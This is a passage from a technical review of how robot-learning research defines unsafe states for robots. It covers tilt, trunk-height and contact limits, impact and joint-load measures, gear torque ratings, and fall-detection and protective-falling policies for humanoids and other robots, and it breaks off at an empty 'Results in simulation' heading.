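| HULK, with capture-point training | −16.2 cm | 5.6° | 130 N |
| HULK, without it | −25.1 cm | 5.9° | 110 N |
| Thor | −27.5 cm | 23.2° | 80 N |
| FALCON | −32.9 cm | 7.9° | 80 N |
| AMO | −70.5 cm | 9.9° | 50 N |

The best controller survived the hardest push even though its capture point went, on average, 16 cm outside its feet. Tilt was a poor guide to which controllers would fall. Thor leaned more than twice as far as AMO under the same push and survived stronger ones, which makes sense because its designers trained it to lean into a force. The capture-point margin ranks the controllers much better, but part of that is probably circular, because falling itself moves the capture point far from the feet.

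The capture-point margin has two other limits. First, *Dynamic Walking* names constant height as the model's largest constraint, which a robot violates when it crouches or jumps. Second, Dang and colleagues used the margin only during training, where a simulator supplies every position and velocity. Nothing checks the capture point when the finished policy runs on the real robot.

### A tall, narrow robot on wheels

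Stretch, made by the company Hello Robot, is a small wheeled base with a mast and a telescoping arm that slides up and down it. Kemp, Edsinger and colleagues (2021), in *The Design of Stretch*, give its width as 34 cm, its weight as 23 kg and its highest working height as 110 cm. They chose a body that stays up without active balancing because falls are a hazard in homes with children and pets. It can still go over, and Hello Robot's *Robot Safety Guide* lists three ways:

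- the base is moving at a moderate or fast speed and hits a bump, a threshold or some other change in the floor
- the arm is raised high and pushes or pulls hard enough on something
- the robot drives over a drop such as a stair or a curb

The bump is a capture-point problem because the base stops while the rest of the body keeps moving, and a robot on wheels can't take a step to recover. With the illustrative dimensions used earlier (0.17 m and 0.6 m), the capture point passes the edge of the base at about 0.69 m/s. Lowering the centre of mass to 0.4 m raises that speed to about 0.84 m/s. These figures are rough, but they show why Stretch restricts fast driving when its arm is up and its tool sticks out beyond the base.

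The arm is a matter of leverage. Kemp and colleagues balance the robot's weight against the force on its arm and get a maximum pull of

F = m g b / z

where z is the height of the arm. If the centre of mass is 0.17 m inside the wheel, a 23 kg robot can pull with about 190 N at a height of 0.2 m but only about 35 N at 1.1 m. A tilt sensor gives no warning of this, because the robot stands upright until the pull exceeds the limit. Stretch does estimate contact forces from its motor currents, though, and it knows how high its arm is, so it could in principle compute this margin as it works.

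Both calculations somewhat overestimate the robot's stability. Stretch stands on three wheels, so its support area is a triangle, and Kemp and colleagues report that in practice it tips over the triangle's sides. If the centre of mass is a third of the way from the drive wheels towards the third wheel, the distance to the edge falls from 0.17 m to at most 0.11 m, and the tipping angle falls from 16 degrees to less than 11.

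At the edge of a stair, a robot can be upright and barely moving, with its arm folded, and still lose its support area and fall if its wheels turn any further. Stretch has sensors that detect such drops, but according to its guide, they don't stop the base, and users should keep the robot at least 3 metres from ledges. Stretch can also detect when its body has tilted past a safe threshold, and users can configure it to stop when that happens, but a wheel may already be over the edge by then.

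Together, the guide's warnings give a usable definition of unsafe states for this kind of body. Stretch is unsafe when it leans past a set angle, drives too fast or pulls too hard for the height of its arm, or has a wheel with no floor under it. None of these conditions depends on what the robot is fetching or for whom, although the last depends on the surroundings as well as the body.

### Torso tilt

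Legged robots mostly use simpler conditions, and tilt is the simplest. Measuring it requires only an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a small package of gyroscopes and accelerometers that many robots already have in the torso.

Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, gave an early example on real hardware. Their robot was Minitaur, a four-legged machine that weighs about 7 kg, and it learned to walk by trial and error on the floor of a lab. Each fall cost more than 12 seconds of getting up, which was longer than a whole practice run, and could damage the motors. They defined the safety margin as

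g(x) = min(π/12 − |pitch|, π/6 − |roll|)

The limits are 15 degrees for pitch, the lean forwards or backwards, and 30 degrees for roll, the lean to the side. The body is presumably longer than it is wide, so on geometry alone the pitch limit would be the looser one. The limits therefore look like practical choices rather than the angles at which the robot would tip over.

Ha and colleagues used these same limits in every experiment. The robot learned to walk forwards and backwards on flat ground, on a foam mattress and on rubber doormats full of crevices, and it also learned to turn left and right on flat ground. So the definition was independent of the task in a fairly strong sense. The training data was still task-specific, because the robot learned a separate policy and safety estimate for each task and shared no experience between tasks.

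In simulation, the robot fell about 40 times while learning with the constraint and more than 100 times without it. A fixed penalty for tilting did even better when its weight was exactly right, but Ha and colleagues argue that searching for that weight is infeasible on a real robot. The constraint may have allowed about 40 falls partly because it applied to the average margin, so a policy could satisfy it while occasionally exceeding the limit.

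Fixed tilt limits were most restrictive on the mattress, where the robot most needed room to tilt, because the gaits that worked there tilted the torso more to lift the feet higher. Slopes also reduce the room left to tilt. A Minitaur standing with its body parallel to a 10-degree slope has only 5 degrees of pitch left before it reaches the limit. A slope does bring a wheeled robot closer to tipping, but a legged robot can shift its feet until its centre of mass is back over the middle of its support area, and then the smaller margin overstates the risk.

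Simulators use much larger angles. The *falling* check in OmniGibson, a simulator of household tasks, treats a robot as toppled when the vertical component of its up-axis drops below 0.75, which corresponds to about 41 degrees. An example in the documentation of mjlab, a library for training robots in simulation, labels a robot "fallen" at 1 radian, or 57 degrees. The Real-World RL Suite sets its limit close to 90 degrees. A rigid humanoid that tips at 8 degrees is already falling at any of these angles. That hardly matters in a simulator, where the check only ends a training run that has already failed. A filter on a real robot has to act much earlier, so one that uses a simulator's threshold would detect a fall too late to prevent it.

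### Trunk height

A tilt test won't detect a robot that has collapsed straight down, with its knees folded and its torso upright, but a check for minimum torso height will.

In simulation, checking whether a robot has dropped below a minimum height takes one line of code, but the result depends on where height is measured from. *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations*, from the robot-learning framework Isaac Lab, includes such a check and notes that it supports only flat terrain, because it measures height in the fixed coordinates of the simulated world. Suppose the minimum is 0.4 m and a humanoid's pelvis is normally 0.7 m above its feet. After walking 5 metres down a 10-degree slope, the robot is about 0.87 m lower than where it started, so the check counts it as fallen even though it is still upright. If it collapses on a platform a metre high, the check misses the fall because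 the pelvis is still above the 0.4 m minimum.

The remedy is to measure the robot's height from the ground directly below it, as Oh and colleagues did for the Go2. A real robot must then either map the terrain with a camera or laser scanner, or work out its height from its joint angles while at least one foot is firmly on the ground.

Height is a good measure for robots that always work at about the same stance, but it suits humanoids less well because many of their jobs involve bending down. Dang and colleagues commanded their G1 to hold its base at heights from 0.5 to 0.8 m, so a minimum of 0.6 m would have ruled out part of the robot's normal range.

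### Contact by any part other than a foot

If a knee, an elbow or the torso touches the ground, something has probably gone wrong. Checking for this contact works on any terrain and doesn't require a tilt angle or a height. Isaac Lab's version takes a list of body parts and ends the run if the recent contact force on any of them exceeds a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much force each part can take.

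A simulator calculates every contact force exactly, but real robots often have no force sensors on their shins or backs and must infer contact from motor currents or a sudden change in motion. The contact condition also gives less warning than the others. Tilt and height change gradually during a fall, but the force on the torso may stay at zero until the torso hits the floor.

The contact condition gives false alarms when contact is useful. Dang and colleagues had the real G1 carry a small fridge against its chest and a canister against its side, and it completed all four trials with each object. A check like Isaac Lab's, which uses the total force on a body part regardless of what is touching it, could have flagged all eight trials. Counting only contact with the floor would avoid this, but the robot would then have to identify what it is touching. The condition suits a four-legged robot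 like the Go2 better, because the Go2 has little reason to put weight on anything except its feet.

### Three conditions on a robot that jumps

Oh and colleagues combined all three conditions in the Go2's safety margin because each covers cases the others miss. Jumping a gap tests that choice well because the robot has no support area in mid-air, so the tipping angle and the capture point mean very little, while clearance, tilt and contact still apply.

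Oh and colleagues designed their filter to fix a problem with a simpler one, whose only goal was to reach the far side. With the simpler filter, the robot made the jump but still failed in about a quarter of all simulated episodes. Their stricter goal, which they call "strict reach–avoid–stay", requires the robot to reach the far side safely and stay there safely from the moment it arrives.

Training had two stages, and in both an adversary pushed the simulated robot's torso with forces of up to 30 N. In the first stage, the system learned which states on the far side would allow the robot to remain there safely. In the second, it learned to reach one of those states, and any other arrival on the far side counted as a failure. Landing nose-down and too fast was therefore a failure even if only the robot's feet had touched the ground so far.

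Over 1,000 simulated episodes, this filter got the robot across in 89.7% and kept it out of the unsafe set in 86.9%. The robot completed the whole task in 86.9%. The filter that considered only the unsafe set used the same definition of unsafe and kept the robot safe about as often, so adding the task to the filter didn't reduce safety. Oh and colleagues also showed a real Go2 making the jump, but reported no success rate for it.

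A robot also doesn't have to measure every quantity in its definition of unsafe. On board, the filter receives the direction of gravity, the body's rotation speed, the joint positions and velocities, and a 17 by 11 grid of terrain heights, but not contact force. During training, the simulator used contact force to label states as unsafe, and a neural network learned to estimate the danger from the signals the robot does have. This makes non-foot contact a more practical condition than the lack of contact sensors suggests, provided that simulated contacts resemble real ones.

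### Crawling, rolling and getting up

Tilt, height and contact limits all assume that the robot should be standing, so a robot getting up off the floor violates all three from the start. OmniGibson's documentation reflects this assumption, describing its check as one for "any navigation-type tasks".

Ha and colleagues dealt with this by using a hand-designed routine to stand Minitaur back up and applying the tilt constraint only while it learned to walk. This was easy enough for Minitaur because its body is simple.

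*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) defines a fall for a robot whose whole task is standing up. The robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with a wheel at the end of each. It counts as fallen when all six wheel joints are higher than the hip joints, which means it is more or less upside down. The check needs the joint positions and the direction of gravity, and a slope hardly affects it because it compares parts of the robot with each other. In simulation, a policy trained only on flat ground also stood the robot up on a 10-degree slope. The real robot stood up from all 19 starting poses that the team tried, nine of them deliberately difficult.

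The definition is so lenient that a Tachyon 3 lying on its side would probably not count as fallen. Ishihara and colleagues added a separate constraint that the body must never touch the floor, and training came close to satisfying it, with a contact rate of 0.6% in the final version. They also constrained the final pose and required the body to be level at the end. Those two constraints describe the task rather than any danger, since the method expresses everything the robot should do as a constraint.

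The table applies the four conditions to a humanoid that is deliberately doing something harmless. The tilt limit is 45 degrees, and the minimum trunk height is 0.4 m above the local ground. The last column adapts Tachyon 3's rule to feet.

| Deliberate movement | Tilt | Trunk height | Non-foot contact | Both feet above the hips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep crouch | No alarm | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
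| Crawling on hands and knees | False alarm | Likely false alarm | False alarm | No alarm |
| Forward roll | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm while upside down |
| Getting up from lying face down | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm | No alarm |

The rule about feet and hips raises the fewest false alarms, but it would count a humanoid that has just fallen flat on its face as safe. Changing the thresholds won't fix this, because a robot that lay down gently and one that fell from standing height can end up in exactly the same posture. The two differ in how fast they were moving when they reached the floor and how hard they hit it.

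## How hard is too hard for an impact or a joint load?

To tell a damaging fall from a gentle lie-down, an engineer has to choose a quantity to measure during the landing and set a limit on it. The choice of quantity matters at least as much as the limit.

### The same drop, stopped in 5 or 50 milliseconds

Suppose the part of a falling humanoid that lands first acts like a 5 kg mass dropped from 1.2 m. It reaches the floor at

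v = √(2 × 9.81 × 1.2) ≈ 4.9 m/s

and carries about 24 newton-seconds of momentum, all of which the floor has to remove. *Impulse* is force multiplied by the time it acts, so the average stopping force is the momentum divided by the stopping time.

| | Stops in 5 ms | Stops in 50 ms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact speed | 4.9 m/s | 4.9 m/s |
| Impulse | 24 N·s | 24 N·s |
| Average force | 4,850 N | 485 N |
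| Average deceleration | 99 times gravity | 9.9 times gravity |
| Stopping distance | 12 mm | 121 mm |

Under a force limit of 2,000 N, only the 5 ms stop counts as unsafe. Under a speed limit of 4 m/s, both landings do, and under an impulse limit of 30 N·s, neither does. No impulse limit can separate the two landings, because both have the same impulse.

Bare metal stops much faster than this. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped a 5 kg mass from 1 m and recorded a peak force of 86,800 N with no padding. A 6 mm pad of a soft material that stiffens under impact cut the peak to 25,800 N, and a 12 mm pad cut it to 11,200 N. The mass hit with the same momentum each time, 22 N·s. If the force rose and fell steadily and the mass didn't bounce, the stops took roughly 0.5, 1.7 and 4 ms.

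The 5 kg in the example is an *effective mass*, meaning how heavy the robot seems at the point of contact, which is usually less than its full weight. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) gives the standard formula:

impulse = −Λv, where Λ = (J H⁻¹ Jᵀ)⁻¹

H describes how the robot's mass is distributed, and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the part that hits. A hand on a loose arm has a small effective mass because the elbow folds when the hand lands.

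Gears reduce this benefit. When an impact bends a joint with a 100:1 gear, the motor has to spin 100 times as fast as the joint, and its inertia at the joint is multiplied by 100². One gear in Harmonic Drive's *Engineering Data SHD-2SH Units* (2019) weighs 0.91 kg and has an inertia of 0.0000282 kg·m² on the motor side. At the joint, that becomes 0.28 kg·m², about the same as a 3 kg weight on the end of a 30 cm forearm. If the inertia at the joints is high enough, the robot hits the ground as if they were locked.

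### What breaks

Wang and colleagues also dropped joint modules from 1 m onto concrete. Unpadded joints failed after about 20 drops, with jammed gears or deformed structures, while padded ones still worked after more than 40. In tests of a whole 42 kg humanoid without padding, one or two dynamic falls cracked housings, damaged circuit boards and jammed or broke actuators. With padding, the robot got through more than 30 falls in a row.

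These failures have different causes. A housing cracks where force is concentrated on a small area, so pressure matters as well as force. A force of 1,000 N produces a pressure of 10 megapascals (MPa) over one square centimetre but only 1 MPa over ten. Sudden acceleration can damage a circuit board even if nothing touches it, and a gear tooth breaks when the torque through it is too high.

Limiting the impulse of a landing doesn't always protect a robot's joints. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, trained a 12.45 kg one-legged hopping robot to do front flips, with a penalty on contact impulse to soften its landings. The real robot completed one flip, then broke a gear in its ankle on the second landing. Two motors drive the ankle through a closed linkage, which can redistribute the force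 of an impact, so a smaller impulse at the foot doesn't guarantee a smaller load on each gear.

Kang and colleagues then penalised an estimate of the gear load itself:

load = Jᵀλ / Δt

Here λ is the contact impulse, Δt is the length of a simulation step, and Jᵀ converts a force on the foot into joint torques. They averaged this over each control interval, and the training run had a 50% chance of ending whenever the average exceeded a critical threshold. The new policy landed on one corner of the foot and rolled, which spread the impact over a longer time. The estimated peak torque on the gear fell from about 21 to 17 N·m, and the robot completed eight flips without a failure. One broken gear and eight successful flips are too few to locate the gear's limit precisely, but they suggest that contact impulse was the wrong thing to penalise.

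### Eight ways to measure a load

| Quantity | What it helps to protect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak contact force | Shells and covers | How small the contact area was, and loads inside the robot |
| Impulse | Nothing by itself, but it shows how much motion the impact removed | Whether the stop was sudden |
| Acceleration | Circuit boards, cameras and other mounted parts | Damage at the point of contact |
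| Joint reaction force | Bearings, shafts and bolts | Torque on the gear teeth |
| Torque relative to its rating | Gears | Wear from earlier loads |
| Motor current | Motor windings and electronics | Impact loads on gears and structure |
| Impact speed | Anything about to land | How hard the floor is |
| Joint-limit strikes | End stops and the parts behind them | Loads in the middle of a joint's range |

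Impact speed is the only one of these measures that an engineer can always check before contact. Checking it in simulation also doesn't require accurate contact forces, which are harder to compute than speeds.

Impact force is difficult to measure on a real robot because impacts are so short. A controller running 50 times a second has 20 ms steps. If it receives the average force over each step, the 5 ms stop in the example reads as about 1,200 N instead of 4,850 N, while the 50 ms stop still reads as about 485 N. Averaging reduces the tenfold difference to a factor of about two and a half, so a force limit needs a stated averaging time. Wang and colleagues point out that pad-type force sensors often take only 50 to 250 readings a second, so they wrapped their robot in a film that permanently records peak pressure. The film works well in a laboratory but provides no signal for a controller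 to react to.

Motor current is easier to obtain, since motor controllers generally measure it already. *Development of Bidirectional Series Elastic Actuator with Torsion Coil Spring* (2024) describes landing tests on a one-legged robot with springs in its joints. Freeing the knee's spring lowered the knee motor's peak current from about 850 to 600 milliamps, and the researchers inferred that the load on the actuator had fallen by about 30%. But current indicates only the torque that the motor produces. In a sudden impact, the gear also carries the torque that accelerates the motor, so Kang and colleagues estimated the load from both the motor's torque and the measured acceleration of the joint.

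### Where the limits come from

Torque limits most often come from a data sheet, but "the torque limit" can refer to several numbers. Harmonic Drive lists four for its size 25, 100:1 gear.

| Rating | Torque | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated torque | 47 N·m | Reference load for calculating service life |
| Average torque | 75 N·m | Highest average over a whole operating cycle |
| Repeated peak torque | 110 N·m | Highest torque for normal acceleration and braking |
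| Momentary peak torque | 184 N·m | Highest torque in an emergency stop or collision |

If the gear in a humanoid's knee briefly carries a load q of 120 N·m, its normalised safety margin, (L − q)/L, is −0.09 when the limit L is the repeated peak torque and 0.35 when it is the momentary peak. The repeated peak is the right limit for ordinary walking, and the momentary peak is right for a rare fall. Using the rated torque would give −1.55 and classify much of the robot's normal movement as unsafe. These limits can differ even more in other gears. ROBOTIS's *DYD-17* lists a gear rated at 11 N·m that can take 44 N·m when accelerating and 96 N·m in an emergency stop.

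Even the momentary peak is partly a budget. Harmonic Drive limits the number of such events to

N = 10,000 / (2 × (n/60) × i × t)

where n is the joint's speed in revolutions per minute, i is the gear ratio and t is how long the peak lasts in seconds. For a joint turning at 60 revolutions per minute through a 100:1 gear, with peaks of 10 ms, that allows 5,000 events. The limits are also statistical, since the nominal service life is the point at which a bearing inside the gear has a 50% chance of having failed. That life falls with the cube of the average torque, so doubling the torque cuts it to an eighth.

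A motor's continuous torque rating is instead based on heat. According to Kollmorgen's *Managing PM AC Servo Motor Overloads* (2025), motors routinely exceed their continuous rating for milliseconds at a time, and drive amplifiers can typically supply peak current for up to 4 or 5 seconds. A motor at 1.5 times its continuous rating may be safe for 20 ms but overheat if it stays there. A safety condition based on torque alone can't distinguish these cases, so the robot's state would have to include the temperature of the motor windings. Kollmorgen's *Technical Data Terminology* also gives the published ratings a tolerance of ±10% and assumes an ambient temperature of 40 °C.

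In *SafeFall* (2025), simulated joint torque peaked at 2.47 times its limit during impact, even with a protective policy. Whether that torque would break the joint depends on which rating the limit came from.

Engineers can also calculate a limit from **material tests**. *MOBIUS* (2025), on a two-legged robot that also crawls and climbs, estimates that a torque of 2.5 N·m puts a bending stress of 496 MPa on its gear teeth. Test data for that type of steel suggest that the teeth would last about 280,000 cycles at this stress, or 78 hours of walking if a leg takes one step per second and every step loads the teeth this much. The gear eventually breaks even though no single step is unsafe. Fatigue life varies a lot between nominally identical parts, so this kind of estimate is probably good for ruling out a gear that would fail within a day but much less reliable for predicting the hour of failure.

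**Shock tests** measure the breaking point directly. ASTM's *Standard Test Methods for Mechanical-Shock Fragility of Products, Using Shock Machines* (2023) describes them for goods in transit. The tester fixes the product to a falling table and increases the change in speed, perhaps by 0.13 m/s at a time, until something breaks, then uses longer shocks and increases the acceleration in the same way. Damage requires both a large enough change in speed and a high enough acceleration.

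Because a product is safe here as long as it stays within either limit, its overall safety margin is the larger of the two. Taking the smallest margin is right when exceeding any one limit causes damage. Suppose a camera breaks only if it exceeds both 3 m/s and 40 times gravity. In the 50 ms stop from the example, its speed margin is −0.62 and its acceleration margin is 0.75, so it survives, although taking the smaller margin would classify the landing as unsafe.

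Shock tests have their own uncertainty. ASTM reports that repeated measurements of the critical speed change had standard deviations of 0.17, 0.37 and 0.55 m/s for three types of packaged item. At an impact speed of about 4.9 m/s, an error of 0.55 m/s either way corresponds to a drop height anywhere from about 0.9 m to about 1.5 m. The limits also usually differ by direction, and finding each one means breaking something, which is affordable for a camera but too expensive for most humanoids.

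Limits can also come from **experience**, which covers failures that nobody thought to calculate but usually gives only a rough range. Wang and colleagues compared their simulated map of impacts with the damage on scrapped humanoids, and the two broadly matched. Their unpadded joints survived repeated 1 m drops before failing at around the twentieth, so whether a 1 m drop is safe for such a joint depends partly on how many it has already taken.

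### Load limits on a jumping bicycle robot

The Ultra Mobility Vehicle, the bicycle robot whose training conditions mixed body limits with a task limit, shows how these quantities work together. It weighs 23.5 kg and can jump onto a 1-metre table, so it often operates close to what its hardware can take. Besides the limits on motor torque, wheel speed and body contact, *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* lists three more that come from the body. A simulated training run also ends if:

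- a wheel lands too fast
- the total mechanical power, which stands in for electrical current, is too high
- a joint reaches the end of its range

Engineers have to set a separate torque limit for each part. The maximum torque is 218 N·m for the joint that swings the robot's heavy upper body but only 6.25 N·m for the steering, so a single limit for the whole robot would either severely restrict the upper-body joint or fail to protect the steering.

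The remaining condition, straying too far from the reference motion, isn't a damage limit, as the front flip shows. The robot physically can't follow the flip's reference motion exactly, so it has to deviate somewhat even when it does the flip well. Straying further might mean that the robot has failed to learn the flip, but it doesn't by itself strain a motor or crack a frame.

The team ended the run at any violation because they regarded violations such as an excessive landing speed as immediate failures that could damage the hardware, and they didn't want the robot to learn to recover from them. This deters violations because the robot earns a positive reward on an average step, so it loses all the reward it would have earned later if the run ends early. Although the limits are based on the robot's body, the incentive to respect them is this lost reward, whose size depends on the task.

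Training starts with looser limits and tightens them as the policy improves, because an untrained policy would exceed a strict limit almost immediately and learning could stall. Only the final limits are meant to describe the hardware, so the real robot might not survive a run that is allowed to continue early in training. The robot's four policies also didn't all use the same conditions. Each used some or all of a shared list of body limits, so the list is more a set of options than a single definition applied to every task.

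The power limit also shows that some hardware limits are choices. The battery's protective software originally allowed 4,640 W for 23 ms. A jump onto the table draws a quarter-second surge that peaks at about 4,500 W. The team raised the limit to 7,356 W for 80 ms, which moved the boundary of the unsafe set without any change to the battery cells. They accepted that the battery would wear out after fewer charges because they valued jumping more than battery life.

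The finished robot jumped onto and off the table 15 times in a row, and it landed its front flip without any joint reaching its end stop. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the limits contributed, because there was no comparison against policies trained without them.

### Two studies of falling humanoids

Two studies from late 2025 scored simulated falls of the Unitree G1 humanoid on several measures at once, and the measures didn't always agree.

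In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) tested each controller about 100 times in each of 162 set-ups. In 72 set-ups, a force of 350, 550 or 750 N pushed the standing robot's head, torso or pelvis from one of eight directions. In another 72, a 750 N force pushed the robot while it walked at one of three speeds. In the last 18, a joint in the left leg lost all torque as the robot walked.

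They compared a policy trained to fall safely with three alternatives: the robot's ordinary standing and walking policies, switching off all motor torque, and holding the starting pose. They measured contact force, the kinetic energy of each body part (½mv²), and a quantity they call "actuation impulse". For a joint at angle q, this is

- the joint's speed, if q is in the outer 5% of its range and moving towards the stop
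- zero otherwise

This measure can be understood as a warning that a joint is about to strike its end stop. Despite its name, it isn't an impulse, because it includes neither mass nor force. A light wrist and a heavy hip moving at the same speed get the same score.

| Controller | Contact force | Kinetic energy | "Actuation impulse" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No torque | Highest | Highest | Highest |
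| Ordinary policy | Higher than holding the pose | Higher than holding the pose | Higher than holding the pose |
| Hold the starting pose | Slightly below the ordinary policy | Slightly below the ordinary policy | **Lowest** |
| Trained to fall | **Lowest** | **Lowest** | Slightly higher than holding the pose |

Holding the pose is safest if joint-limit strikes matter most, but the trained policy is safest if contact force matters more. This is probably because a robot holding a stiff pose keeps its joints away from their stops but doesn't control which part of its body hits the floor. The trained policy braces the robot with its arms bent into a triangle, which reduces the force on the head, torso and pelvis and increases it on the wrists. It also drives the waist joint harder towards its stop. Shi and colleagues accept this because they judge the G1's waist hardware strong enough, but the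 formula doesn't include the strength of that hardware.

In an earlier attempt by the same team, a robot exploited a badly chosen measure. The team rewarded it directly for bracing with its arms, and it pushed them out straight against the ground, which would probably have broken the joints on a real robot.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, trained a policy called FIRM, starting from five human demonstrations, to fall safely and stand up again. Their G1 humanoid was 1.3 m tall and weighed 35 kg. They simulated 512 robots at a time on uneven ground for 7.5 seconds and averaged the results over five repeats. To assess damage, they measured the peak impulse on the robot's base, the base's average acceleration, and the peak internal force across the joints.

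The comparison of FIRM with other methods included a "freezing" robot, but this robot went limp because its motors produced no torque. It had the highest accelerations and joint forces, and its base took several impacts, with peaks above 400 N. FIRM had the lowest base impulse and base acceleration of the methods compared.

However, average peak joint force differed little among the active methods. It was 41.2 N for FIRM and 41.0 to 43.1 N for four simpler versions of the system, with spreads of 17 to 21 N around each average. These differences are too small to say much about which version is safer for the joints.

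The joint-force figures are also surprisingly small. A 35 kg robot standing still on two feet puts roughly 170 N through each ankle, so a peak of 41 N can't be the largest joint reaction force in the usual sense. It might be an average over many joints, or it might leave out some of the load. An engineer who compared these numbers with a hip bearing's data-sheet limit would badly overestimate the robot's safety.

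The two studies do agree about going limp, which came out worst on every damage measure each used to compare it with other responses. These simulations suggest that once a humanoid has started to fall, even holding a fixed pose would be better than cutting motor power. Cutting power is a natural emergency response for many machines, and it may well be the right one for a robot arm bolted to a table.

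## How are delicate sensors and parts given extra protection?

A humanoid's torso shell can survive a knock that would ruin its fingers or the lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) in its head. A single force limit for the whole body therefore can't work. A limit low enough to protect the lidar would make harmless landings on the torso count as unsafe, and a limit high enough to allow those landings could let the lidar break while the robot still counts as safe.

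Sensor makers publish shock limits for their products. Ouster rates its OS1 lidar for shocks that peak at 100 times gravity and last 11 ms, with three in each of six directions. It rates the OS2 for only 25 times gravity over 10 ms, but allows 400 such shocks in each direction. In the earlier example of a 1.2 m drop, the 5 ms stop averaged 99 times gravity. If the force rose and fell like half a sine wave, as it does in these tests, the peak would be about 155 times gravity, above both ratings. The 50 ms stop would peak at about 16 times gravity.

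Padding can protect a robot's parts, but it is hard to use on a sensor that needs a clear view. Wang and colleagues padded their humanoid's joints and panels but left its cameras and lidar exposed. They also simulated 1,300 falls caused by pushes, power cuts, obstacles and slips, and found that the impacts were concentrated on the outer limbs, the hips and the sides of the body. These results show which parts a falling robot tends to land on, but not which of them would break, and a policy that steers the fall needs both kinds of information.

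### A map of fragile and sturdy parts

*SafeFall* describes a protective policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid. The policy takes over when a fall is unavoidable and tries to land the robot on its sturdier parts. *SafeFall* assigns each part a sensitivity weight based on its replacement cost and how much the robot depends on it.

| Vulnerability | Examples | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Head, hands | 1,000 |
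| Medium | Shanks, shoulders | 1 |
| Low | Torso, thighs, elbows | 0.5 |

The weights enter a contact score, which training in simulation tries to keep low:

contact score = (1/N) Σ wᵢ[fᵢ − mᵢg]₊ + 0.3 × max wᵢ[fᵢ − mᵢg]₊

Here wᵢ is the weight assigned to part i, fᵢ is the contact force on it, and mᵢg is the force of gravity on that part alone. [x]₊ equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and N is the number of parts in contact with something. The left-hand term averages the weighted forces over those parts, and the right-hand term adds 30% of the largest one.

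Suppose a part hits the floor with 300 N more than its own weight. The weighted force is 300,000 if the part is the head and 150 if it is the torso. One extra newton on the head adds as much to the weighted force as 2,000 extra newtons on the torso. The policy should therefore accept almost any landing on the torso to avoid touching the floor with its head.

Dividing by N is meant to make the robot spread the load, but it can also lower the score when the load hasn't been spread. If the torso alone lands with 1,000 newtons above its own weight, the score is 500 + 150 = 650. If an elbow then rests on the floor so lightly that its own term is zero, N rises to 2 and the score drops to 400, although the force on the torso hasn't changed.

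### Loads inside the joints

A policy trained only on contact force might save the head by wrecking a shoulder. The team therefore added two more scores, which sum over the joints j:

joint-force score = Σ ‖f_joint,j − f_limit,j‖

torque score = Σ [τⱼ / τ_max,j − 1]₊

In the joint-force score, f_joint,j is the joint reaction force and f_limit,j is the load capacity given in the joint's hardware specifications. In the torque score, τⱼ is the torque the impact puts on the joint, excluding the motor's own output, and τ_max,j is the actuator's maximum rated torque. The torque score stays at zero until the impact torque on a joint exceeds this rating.

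The joint-force formula, as printed, has no such cut-off. A joint under no load would score as badly as one at twice its limit. This is probably a mistake, since the aim is to prevent excessive loads, but anyone who copies the formula would need to add the cut-off.

The contact score leaves out forces between neighbouring parts, such as a thigh and a shank. Simulators give each part an approximate shape, and these shapes often overlap slightly at a joint where the real parts fit together. The simulator treats the overlap as a collision and pushes the parts apart with enormous forces that would not occur on a real robot. With a weight of 1,000 on the hand, a spurious force at the wrist would outweigh everything else in the score. A real collision between neighbours, such as a forearm folding hard against an upper arm, should still appear in the joint reaction force.

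The policy never receives these forces as inputs, so it has to learn in simulation which movements keep the scores low. On the robot, it gets only joint positions and speeds, the tilt and rotation rate of the body, the direction of gravity and its own recent actions.

### Recognising a fall in time

The protective policy must not take over while the robot is walking normally, so *SafeFall* pairs it with a fall detector, a small neural network with a memory of recent readings. The detector uses the robot's tilt, rotation rate, joint positions and joint speeds, and runs in less than half a millisecond.

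To train it, the team simulated 81,920 runs in which a walking G1 eventually fell. They disturbed each run in one to three of six ways:

- noisy sensors
- pushes
- slips
- trips
- delays in the control system
- a body that behaved differently from the one the walking policy had trained on

Labelling these runs is difficult because a stumble doesn't become a fall at any single moment. The team labelled the early phase of each run safe and the final phase falling, and left the ambiguous phase in between out of training. If the robot hits the ground after 3 seconds, for example, the first 2 seconds are safe and the last 0.1 seconds are falling. The early phase includes stumbles the robot recovered from, which teaches the detector not to react to every wobble.

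The team also tried other ways of labelling.

| Labelled as falling | Ambiguous phase | False alarm rate | Warning before impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last 0.1 s | Left out | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| Last 0.2 s | Left out | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| Last 0.4 s | Left out | 0.16% | 0.70 s |
| Last 0.2 s | Labelled safe | 0.35% | 0.18 s |
| Last third of the run | Labelled falling | 4.1% | 1.22 s |

With the final phase set to 0.2 seconds, leaving out the ambiguous states more than doubled the warning time and cut false alarms by about five-sixths. The paper's headline figures, a 0.06% false alarm rate and a 410 ms warning time, come from this version, although its text attributes them to the 0.1-second version.

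The false alarm rate of 0.06% is a share of individual states, and the detector checks the state 50 times a second, so a robot that never stumbled would still have nearly two false alarms a minute. The rate for calm walking is probably much lower, because the test runs included heavy disturbances and errors tend to come in clusters. When the team gently pushed a real G1, the detector raised no alarms when the robot could recover.

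The detector also depends more on the robot's task than the protective policy does. For a walking controller with a very different gait, the team had to retrain the detector, but the protective policy worked unchanged. The peak contact force was 2,644 N with the policy, compared with 5,287 N in a damping mode, where the joints resist movement without holding a pose. Both controllers were for walking, so this doesn't show how well the detector or the policy would work on a humanoid that is kneeling to lift a box.

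### Results in simulation

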